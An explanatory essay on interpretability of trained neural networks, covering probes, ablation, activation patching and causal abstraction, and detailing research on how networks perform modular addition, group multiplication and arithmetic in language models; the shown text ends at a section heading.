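# Can interpreting trained neural networks show how they work, and not only what they do?

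## What a functional account of a trained network is

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds the results, in most designs applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, and passes on a single number, its activation. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The trained network has some capacity, meaning an ability to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, such as adding numbers or judging depth from two images, but training provides no description of how it does so. Interpretability is the field that tries to supply that description. Its researchers measure and alter the trained network's activations and make claims about what its parts do, for example that one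 group of units tracks the state of a board game and another adds the last digits of numbers.

In the 1980s, some psychologists built small neural networks, called connectionist models, that reproduced human abilities such as reading words aloud. McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that these networks were neither theories of those abilities nor even simulations of theories. A network that matches human performance does not explain it if nobody knows how the network works, because psychologists then have a second system they don't understand. Green's *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* raised a related objection. A typical connectionist model has dozens or hundreds of units and up to thousands of connections, and neither the units nor the connections correspond to anything known in the domain being modeled.

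McCloskey did allow that networks might help people develop theories. Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, was more hopeful and held that connectionism can supply a small set of general principles that apply across many domains. But somebody has to derive a statement that a theory could use from the trained network, and it is not obvious what kind of statement that would be.

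### Three descriptions of one network

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses a toy network small enough to describe completely. The network takes three numbers, passes them to three hidden units, and sends the activations of those units to a single output. That output is always the sum of the three numbers.

One can describe this network by its inputs and outputs: given x, y and z, it returns x + y + z. That description is true but doesn't explain how the network computes the sum. One can also give a complete list of the weights, nine into the hidden units and three out of them. The list is enough to compute every activation for any input, but it still doesn't tell most people what they want to know when they ask how the network works. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point about language models, which produce text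 by predicting the next word. A complete mathematical description of such a model would be a giant composite function, and useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They call it the "re-description fallacy" to treat "it only predicts the next word" or "it only multiplies matrices" as if it settled how the system is organised inside.

A functional characterisation describes what a part or process inside the system computes or contributes. For the toy network, it might be that one hidden unit holds x + y, another holds z, and the output adds the two.

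Algebra shows why this is a separate claim. Suppose each unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged. Let W be the grid of nine weights into the hidden units and v the three weights out of them. The output is then v · W · (x, y, z), and the network adds correctly on every input exactly when vW = (1, 1, 1). Infinitely many choices of the twelve weights satisfy that equation. In network A the hidden units hold x + y, z and 0. In network B they hold y + z, x and 0. In network C each holds a third of the total. All three have the same input-output description, so no test of their sums can tell them apart. A person can see the difference by reading a list of twelve weights, but nobody can do that with billions.

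### Marr, Cummins and Egan

Philosophers and psychologists worked out what a functional account is well before anyone trained a language model. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The top level is what the system computes and why that computation suits the task. The middle level is the algorithm, including its steps and intermediate quantities. The bottom level is the hardware, whether neurons or silicon. In Marr's example of edge detection, the top-level explanation is that the visual system computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a function that smooths the image and measures how brightness changes across it. This helps an animal to see because, in our world, sharp changes that show up at several scales at once tend to mark real boundaries. How neurons carry out the calculation is a separate question. Vilas, Adolfi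 and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, recommend the same scheme for artificial networks. Millière and Buckner place mechanistic interpretability at Marr's middle level, since it is the search for the organised parts and operations that produce a network's behaviour.

In "Functional Analysis" (1975), Robert Cummins explained a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities and showing that exercising these in the right order amounts to exercising the whole. An assembly line's capacity, for example, is explained by the simple jobs done along it. The function of a part is whatever it contributes to the capacity being explained. The heart's function is to pump in an account of how blood carries oxygen round the body, but it would have a different function in an account of how the body produces sounds that a doctor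 can listen to.

Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, describes a kind of explanation that identifies a familiar mathematical function computed by the whole system, such as addition, integration or vector subtraction, without first dividing the system into parts. On Egan's definition, a physical system computes addition if and only if its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that, whenever it goes into the state for n and then the state for m, this causes it to go into the state for n + m. This description doesn't mention a task such as vision or reaching, and the same function could serve several tasks. Explaining a particular capacity therefore also requires facts about the surroundings in which the system normally works.

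Egan warns against confusing this with Cummins's functional analysis, which may also use mathematical functions to describe its steps. The difference matters most where a network does not divide neatly into parts. One of Egan's examples is Sebastian Seung's model of how the brain holds the eyes still between movements. A network in the brainstem receives pulses that encode eye velocity and integrates them in the mathematical sense, accumulating them into a record of eye position. Only the state of the entire network represents that position; no single unit or smaller group of units does. An account that assigned each quantity to its own component would therefore miss what this network does.

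Some philosophers of neuroscience do insist on something close to that. David Kaplan and Carl Craver hold that a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to components of the mechanism and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components. Otherwise, they argue, it merely describes the behaviour. Egan replies that a computational theory does more than describe. Kepler's laws describe how planets move without implying that planets compute them, whereas a computational theory claims that the system produces its behaviour *by* computing the function. That claim predicts outputs far beyond the observed data. It also makes sense of mistakes, as when a hand overshoots a cup because the motor system miscalculated the difference between two positions. Egan grants that a complete explanation also needs the algorithm and the hardware.

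Her defence is convincing for reaching and seeing, where the function (vector subtraction, say) differs from the capacity it explains. It helps less with a network trained to add, because "it computes addition" only restates the task. A more informative account has to describe an intermediate stage inside the network on the way to the sum. So explaining trained networks mostly requires Cummins's division into steps, with a function of Egan's kind attached to each step. The eye-position network shows that a step need not be located in any single unit.

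### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers have three main tools for finding such steps, and the tools support claims of different strength.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs and record one layer's activations for each input as a vector (a list of numbers). They then label each input with the property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and train the classifier to predict the label from the vector. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property.

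A successful probe shows less than it seems to. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the point formally. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about a linguistic property than the sentence does. Under a mild assumption, the paper shows that the word vectors of the language models BERT and ELMo contain exactly as much. Strictly speaking, then, the information was present before the network did anything. A successful probe shows that the information is in a form that this particular probe can pick up. Some of the success may be due to the probe itself, so researchers also train probes on meaningless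 labels as a control. The network also may not use the information that a probe finds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, though only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. They similarly report that artificial networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

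Ablation tests directly whether a network uses a particular part. The researcher removes the part, or sets its activations to zero, and observes how the network's behaviour changes. If performance on some task collapses, the part mattered for that task, at least in the intact network, but the researcher still doesn't know what it was doing. Even the finding that it mattered is hard to interpret, for two reasons. Single units often help encode several unrelated properties, so removing one disturbs many things at once. The remaining parts also respond to the damage. Hu and colleagues describe language models in which later components partly made up for an ablated one, by an amount that varied with the input. They compare this to the zebra finch, in which briefly silencing one song region disrupts the song at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit.

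In activation patching, which many researchers call an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces an internal activation with the one that a different input produced, rather than removing it. Millière and Buckner give the standard example. A language model answers "Paris" when given "The capital of France is" and "Berlin" when given "The capital of Germany is". The researcher stores the activations from the France run, then runs the Germany prompt again with one component's activation overwritten by its stored value. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer.

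Even so, the component might hold either the country, France, or the answer, Paris. Researchers could test this by patching the same stored activation into another prompt, such as "The main language of Germany is". The answer should move towards "French" if the component holds the country, but there is no reason why it should if the component holds the city. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether it affects the output) from its causal role (what operation it performs). They ask researchers to state the operation they have in mind and to derive predictions that would come out differently if the component did something else. Vilas and colleagues complain that a great many studies stop at relevance, locating a neuron or a circuit (a subset of components and connections said to carry out one task) without specifying its operation. This gap has practical consequences.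 In one study of factual recall that Vilas and colleagues cite, researchers found the layers that carried a fact but could not tell from this where an edit would successfully change it.

### The adding network, tested

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a patching experiment confirms a stated role. It is based on causal models, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines as sets of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. An intervention fixes one variable at a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Neural networks and simple algorithms are both causal models, but a network has far more variables. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the matching parts of the network. The underlying idea, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*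 (2021) states it, is that having a certain causal structure means satisfying counterfactual statements about what interventions would do.

For the network that adds three numbers, the proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then returns S + z. The claim is that some site in the network, say one hidden unit, represents S. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3), where it returns 6, and then on (4, 5, 7), storing the site's activation from the second run. We then run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the site's activation with the stored one. If the site holds x + y, it now carries 4 + 5 = 9, the rest of the network supplies z = 3, and the output must be 12. If the site instead holds y + z, it now carries 5 + 7 = 12, the rest supplies x = 1, and the output must be 13.

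Applied to the three networks described earlier, the patch gives:

| Network | What the patched unit holds | Output on (1, 2, 3) | Output after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | 6 | 12 |
| B | y + z | 6 | 13 |
| C | a third of x + y + z | 6 | 9⅓ |

The networks agree on every sum and disagree as soon as someone intervenes. An output of 9⅓ would sink both accounts.

The choice of inputs matters. Had the second input been (4, 5, 6), the first account would have predicted 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and the rival 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, so the experiment could not have distinguished them. The two predictions differ only when x and z change by different amounts from one input to the other. Even when they do differ, a single correct prediction doesn't prove the first account. Suppose the unit holds 2x and the rest of the network supplies y + z − x. The network then returns the right sum before the patch,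 and after it returns 8 + 4 = 12, as the first account predicted. Another pair of inputs would expose the difference. With (2, 2, 3) as the source of the patch, the first account predicts 7 and the network returns 8.

This is why the definition requires agreement on all pairs of inputs. In practice, researchers report the share of patches on which the network does what the algorithm predicts, called interchange intervention accuracy. The algorithm abstracts the network exactly if this figure is 100 per cent, and only approximately if it is lower. The Stanford AI Lab post notes that a network can get every ordinary answer right and still score below 100 per cent. Network B would do so if tested against the algorithm for network A.

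There are far too many ways to match an algorithm's variables to parts of a large network to test them all, so researchers use probes and similar methods to find likely sites before they patch. A variable may be spread over many units, as in Seung's eye-position network, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to such cases. But the more freedom a researcher has in choosing the site, the easier it is to find one that fits, and there are proofs that several different accounts can pass the same tests.

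### When an activation represents something

Many researchers say that an activation *represents* the board, or the subject of the sentence, which is a stronger claim than saying the activation "holds" it. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets three conditions for representing a property. The pattern of activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Millière and Buckner point out that an ordinary probe gives evidence only for the first condition. Testing the second requires an intervention.

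The condition about error distinguishes representing something from only carrying information about it. Smoke carries information about fire, to use an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). In the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense of information, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so information in this sense is never false, but a representation can be. Suppose a disturbance in the adding network gives the unit for x + y the value 4 instead of 3 on the input (1, 2, 3), and the network returns 7 instead of 6. If the unit represents x + y, it has misrepresented it, and this error explains the wrong sum.

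Philosophers disagree about whether the condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves and so do not belong in a list meant for diagnosis. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its own purposes. The condition may well be unnecessary as a definition, but it seems worth keeping as a demand on evidence, because an account that predicts *which* mistakes a network will make is much harder to arrive at by accident than one that fits its successes. The condition also brings in a standard from outside the network. Egan observes that a list of physical transitions contains no mistakes. The output 7 is wrong only if the network is interpreted as adding, and the researcher supplies that interpretation.

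### What interventions reach

Millière and Buckner begin their case for interventions with the weakness of purely behavioural tests. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, which may include the test questions, so it may be retrieving a right answer from memory. Networks are capable of such memorisation, since experimenters have trained them to reproduce random labels for huge numbers of examples, where there was no principle to learn. Good performance therefore doesn't show whether a system has a general method or a very large store of answers. Probes examine a network's internal states, but they only find correlations.

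The philosopher James Woodward defends a view of causation based on interventions, in which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Keeping everything else fixed is very hard in a brain, but in an artificial network a researcher can record every activation, change one, and run the same input again.

One example shows what a finished functional account of a language model can look like. Current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", many models raise the probability of "sat". Olsson and colleagues traced this in 2022 to a pair of heads. The earlier head records at each position which word came just before, so the position of "sat" is marked as preceded by "cat". When the model reaches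 the second "cat", the later head finds the position with that mark and raises the probability of the word there, "sat". The account predicts the same behaviour for a pair of words that never occurred together in training, which a store of memorised pairs would not produce.

I think any reader of the adding example would grant that the argument succeeds against behavioural tests and probes, since a single patch distinguished networks that no number of sums could. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that the methods need access to a model's weights, which companies often withhold, that they can be very expensive to run, and that they may produce illusions of their own. A bigger limitation is that the methods depend on having a good hypothesis to test. A patch revealed the adding network's mechanism because someone had already written down x + y, y + z and their consequences.

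A correct account of a network is a discovery about that network, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from a discovery about the world. A model may solve its task with computations quite unlike those that produced its training data, so a mechanism found in a network that imitates human choices is at first only a hypothesis about human choice. Testing that hypothesis requires other evidence, such as behavioural experiments, new data or measurements on brains. This is close to the possibility that McCloskey left open. The network itself still isn't a theory of a human ability, even after it has been interpreted, but a precise account of it can be a candidate for one.

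Anyone who offers a functional account of a trained network thus has three questions to answer.

A functional account may reflect the method used to produce it rather than the network itself. A probe can learn a labelling itself instead of finding it in the network, and a patch can push a network into states that no real input would produce. Whether the account is true of the network depends largely on which rival accounts the researchers tried to rule out, and on whether the concepts came from the network's behaviour under test or from the researchers' expectations.

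One test of a functional account is whether it describes more than the network's inputs and outputs. The claim "this part does the adding" fails this test, while "this part holds x + y" passes because it predicts 12 where another account of the same perfect adder predicts 13.

A functional account of a trained network should give someone with a theory of a human capacity, such as judging depth or learning from reward, a reason to revise that theory, or at least an experiment to run that nobody had thought of.

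## How networks add numbers

Addition is a good first case because nobody disputes the right answers and people already know several ways to reach them. The adding networks that researchers understand best do addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 12, 9 + 5 makes 2, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

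Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113. It had one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 hidden units. For each pair of numbers, it scored each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counted as its answer. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised them. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking. A network that correctly answers thousands of sums it never saw must have some method, and Nanda and colleagues set out to identify that method from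 the weights.

### Adding angles

The network arranges the numbers in a circle. It places the number a at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, this gives a clock face with p hours. With a larger k, each step from one number to the next covers k hours. The network stores a as the coordinates of its point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), so adding two numbers means adding their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the start, a sum and its remainder after division by p land on the same point.

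But the network has only the coordinates, and adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles. For that it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

These give the coordinates of the point for a + b. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

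A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the c that equals a + b modulo p gets the highest score. This last step takes little computation because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the inputs, so the network can store them as fixed weights.

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour covers 30°, so 9 sits at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 sits at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). For their sum, the cosine identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine identity gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, which is two o'clock. Each candidate answer's score is the cosine of its angle from this point, so 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score cos 30° = 0.87, and 8, directly opposite, scores −1.

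With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 against its 1, and a little noise could make the network pick one of them. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network avoids this by doing the same addition on several circles, each with its own frequency, and adding up the scores. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total. An answer that is off by one scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

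### Replacing the parts with formulas

The first clue was a regularity in the weights. Nanda and colleagues broke the network's number vectors down into waves of different frequencies and found that only six of the 56 frequencies had any noticeable strength. Later parts of the network used five of those six. The researchers supplied the trigonometry, but this pattern in the network gave them a reason to use it.

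They then looked for the identities directly. If the account is right, the hidden units should together produce the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines, with equal weight on each product. For frequency 14, the combination that fed the scores was 44.6 times the product of the cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the sines. The predicted form explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in each of the ten such combinations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95 per cent of the variance in all the scores.

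In ablation tests, removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent. Blocking the ten directions through which the hidden units feed the scores raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

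Those results establish that the five frequencies matter, but they show less about what the hidden units do with them. The most informative experiment on that question replaced the units' activations with formulas. Nanda and colleagues found that a simple formula in a single frequency described each of 433 of the 512 hidden units well. When they overwrote the activations of all 433 with the values of their formulas, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by 3 per cent. When they kept only the parts of the formulas that stand for a + b, the loss fell by 77 per cent, so whatever this account leaves out was slightly harming the network's performance on this task.

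The analysis also showed how the circular method developed during training, which no record of inputs and outputs could show. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network would have done with only the five frequencies, and how well without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network did not use these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it developed the circular method while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed flat. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The researchers could define these measures only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

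*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats this as the most complete demonstration of its kind. It also describes a later explanation of grokking, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one that does the same job with smaller weights. The explanation predicted that a network could lose its general method again or acquire it only in part, and researchers then confirmed both effects.

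### Averaging points instead

The identities contain products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), and a network can't multiply its inputs by only adding vectors. Attention heads can supply these products because they multiply the vectors they fetch by weights that also depend on the inputs. To see what happens when attention can't do this, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention held constant, so that the hidden units received the two number vectors already added together. Both designs learned to add and arranged the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues called the method of adding angles the clock, but the networks with constant attention used a different method.

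Half the sum of two points is the point midway between them. For a and b on the circle, that midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The bracket is a point on the rim at half the angle of a + b. The factor in front of it determines how far from the centre the midpoint lies, and on which side. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. On the twelve-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 9 + 5 both make 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies on the rim at 30°, and the midpoint for 9 + 5 lies directly across the centre at 210°, halfway out. The method finds the answer by identifying the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the method the pizza.

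To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. This also settles which end of the line counts, because 30° and 210° both double to 60°, or two o'clock. Doubling needs no multiplication of the inputs. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t, and two units that pass on only positive totals can produce an absolute value between them. The score for a candidate c comes out as

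|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With one circle and twelve hours, the correct answer 2 scores as follows:

| Sum | Hours between the inputs | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 + 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

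The pizza method fails completely on 10 + 4 because the two points lie opposite each other, which puts their midpoint at the centre of the dial. The midpoint for 11 + 5 is also the centre, although the first sum should make 2 and the second 4. With 59 numbers, no two points lie exactly opposite each other, but some come close.

The score of the right answer should depend on the distance between the inputs in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a measure that is near 0 when distance accounts for all the variation in that score and near 1 when it accounts for none. The measure was 0.17 for their main network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

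A further test compares how small changes to each of the two vectors affect the scores. The pizza uses only the sum of the vectors, so a small change to the vector for a must have exactly the same effect as the same change to the vector for b. In the clock the effects differ, because it multiplies the inputs together. The agreement between the two effects was 99 per cent in the network with constant attention and 33 per cent in the one with ordinary attention.

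The most convincing evidence came from the networks' errors. Zhong and colleagues reduced the number vectors to a single circle, so that no other circle could contribute to the answer. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall, and to zero for pairs at particular distances, as the pizza account predicts. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

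On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores of the constant-attention network. The clock formula, which is wrong for that network, still explained 75 per cent. Someone who had never thought of the pizza formula could easily have taken that result as decent support for the clock formula, with some noise.

Zhong and colleagues also built networks between the two designs by varying how much attention depended on the inputs. Networks with more input-dependent attention mostly learned clocks, those with less mostly learned pizzas, and the change was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more input-dependent attention before they learned clocks. Some networks may use a clock on some of their circles and a pizza on others, and many used neither. Of the transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about a third of those with one layer arranged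 their numbers in clean circles, as did around one in ten of those with two to four layers. In the rest, the numbers lay along lines or on more tangled curves. Zhong and colleagues left these for future study, so they did not explain how most of the networks they trained add numbers.

### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are essentially the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, for example, a number's remainders on division by 3 and by 4 together determine its remainder on division by 12. Adding 9 and 5 this way means adding their remainders on division by 3 (0 + 2 = 2) and by 4 (1 + 1 = 2). The answer is 2, the only hour on the dial that leaves a remainder of 2 both times.

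A prime such as 59 has no smaller divisors to use like this, so the networks use approximate divisors. The paper re-examined a pizza network from Zhong and colleagues' collection. One group of its units had a frequency of 15, so their activity repeated every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers. A unit in that group that responds strongly to *a* also responds strongly to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4, which makes it a rough detector of remainders by 4. Other groups have other spacings, and only the right answer fits them all. The paper found the same pattern in the clock network it examined.

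*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) studies all the units that share a frequency as a single shape, rather than one by one. It argues that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention end up with equivalent shapes, and so with the same algorithm.

Whether this makes clocks and pizzas the same algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. Approximate remainders explain why both kinds of network need several frequencies and why a handful is enough. But we couldn't predict from that description alone that 10 + 4 is harder than 1 + 1 for one network and not for the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* accepts that clocks and pizzas differ at a lower level. The distance test detects a real difference that the more general account leaves out. It seems best to keep both descriptions and say which one a given prediction comes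 from.

### Networks that multiply permutations

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. Another example is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two elements means carrying out one reordering after the other. Order matters here, unlike in addition. If the clock reflects a general method, networks trained on such groups should do something similar.

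*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks learn a general method for combining the elements of a group, and that adding numbers on a clock is a special case. Every element of a group can be written as a matrix, so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On this account, the network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer c. To compare them, it multiplies the product by the inverse of the matrix for c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This total is largest when c is the right answer. For numbers on a clock, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

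The matrix formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variance in the scores for addition modulo 113 and 118. It explained only 46 to 68 per cent for the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon, and 59 per cent for one network trained on the reorderings of five objects, although these networks also had very low error. In every case, only 10 to 20 per cent of the hidden units' activity matched the matrix for the *product*.

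*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) offered a rival account that uses cosets instead of matrices. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, and its cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which it divides the larger group. For the reorderings of five objects, one coset contains every reordering that moves the first object to third place. Suppose b does this, and a moves whatever is in third place to fifth. Then b followed by a moves the first object to fifth place, which narrows the 120 possible answers to 24. A few more facts like this leave a single answer.

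Variance explained can't easily distinguish between these accounts, because a function that marks whether an element belongs to a coset is a combination of entries from the group's matrices. A network that used only cosets would therefore still appear to use matrices by this measure.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried a stricter standard. They described another circuit, meant to unify the two accounts, and turned their description into a mathematical proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Running all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs will always establish such a network's accuracy. A proof that takes much less work has to use some structure in the weights, and if the description of that structure is wrong, the proof guarantees little or nothing. Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from the earlier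 accounts alone, but their own account gave a strong one for a little under half of the networks they trained. The dispute is partly settled at best, but researchers can now ask whether an account yields a strong guarantee, which has a definite answer, instead of which formula fits better.

### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, without being trained specifically for it, and they do so in the same weights they use for everything else. At least three research groups have tried to work out how these models add.

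Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with between six and eight billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested each on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran single numbers through GPT-J and found that its activations contained waves that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a component that grew steadily with the size of the number. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, so they proposed that the model stores numbers on a helix with several circles. For 36, the position on the circle of period 10 encodes the final 6, the position on the circle of period 2 encodes that the number is even, and the position along the line encodes its approximate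 size. They also included a circle of period 100, partly because that period showed up strongly and partly, as they acknowledge, because people count in tens.

They tested this with a variant of activation patching. They copied the helix's nine-number description of the number a into a run on a different sum, in place of the model's real activations for a. If the helix captures what the model uses, the score for the original answer should rise nearly as much as it does with the real activations. In GPT-J it rose by 7.21, against 8.34 for the real activations. The nine directions in which the activations vary most, chosen without any theory, gave 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on some other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by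 1.5, so the model probably stores numbers in other ways too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position in the text. The hidden units of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important hidden units with fitted waves and silenced all the other hidden units, the model did about 75 per cent as well as with the real inputs to those important units.

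Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but that claim goes further than their evidence. They show helices for a and b going in and a helix for a + b coming out, but the pizza algorithm would also start with circles for the inputs and end with a point for the sum. The two algorithms differ in how the network computes the output from the inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses trigonometric identities, but say that neither they nor Nanda and colleagues could isolate that computation. They also cite the pizza algorithm as a reason to think that the model might use other methods alongside the clock.

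The researchers suspect that the model uses circles, even though it could add along a line, because the line is too noisy. Adding along a line is like using a slide rule, whose accuracy is limited by how precisely someone can read it. Digits avoid this problem because a small error doesn't turn a 5 into a 6. In preliminary tests, GPT-J would have been much less accurate if it had added along the line alone.

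### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They too studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama3 models, and covered all four arithmetic operations. They used patching to find a circuit for arithmetic in the smaller Llama model that preserved 96 per cent of the full model's performance. In the middle and late layers, about 200 hidden units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for correct answers.

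Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these units against the two numbers in the problem, and many showed a recognizable pattern. One unit in the smaller Llama model is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain interval. For 226 − 68, several such units are active. Each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rough rules, none sufficient alone, with no overall procedure connecting them.

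To test it, they silenced all the units of one type and compared accuracy on sums where the rule applied and sums where it didn't. Accuracy fell further where the rule applied, by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent. The drop may have been limited because other rules still supported the right answer. They also chose, for each sum, the units whose rules should apply to it. Silencing those units reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of units with unrelated rules.

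A set of rough rules should fail in some places, and all these models do make mistakes, which the account was less successful at explaining. Nikankin and colleagues first guessed that the models get a sum wrong when too few rules cover it, but wrong answers had *more* relevant units than right ones. Their other guess, that the units promote the right answer too weakly in those cases, found only slight support. Neither guess lets us predict which sums a model will get wrong, whereas the pizza account predicted difficulty at particular distances.

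The researchers defined the types of rule by looking at the plots and writing down the patterns they recognised. They counted a unit as following a rule if its strongest responses overlapped sufficiently with the sums that the rule covers. They classified 91 per cent of the important units this way, and they acknowledge as a limitation that the categories were devised by humans. With enough categories and a lenient threshold, most units would probably fit somewhere. The ablations are stronger evidence than the 91 per cent figure because they could have failed.

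### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

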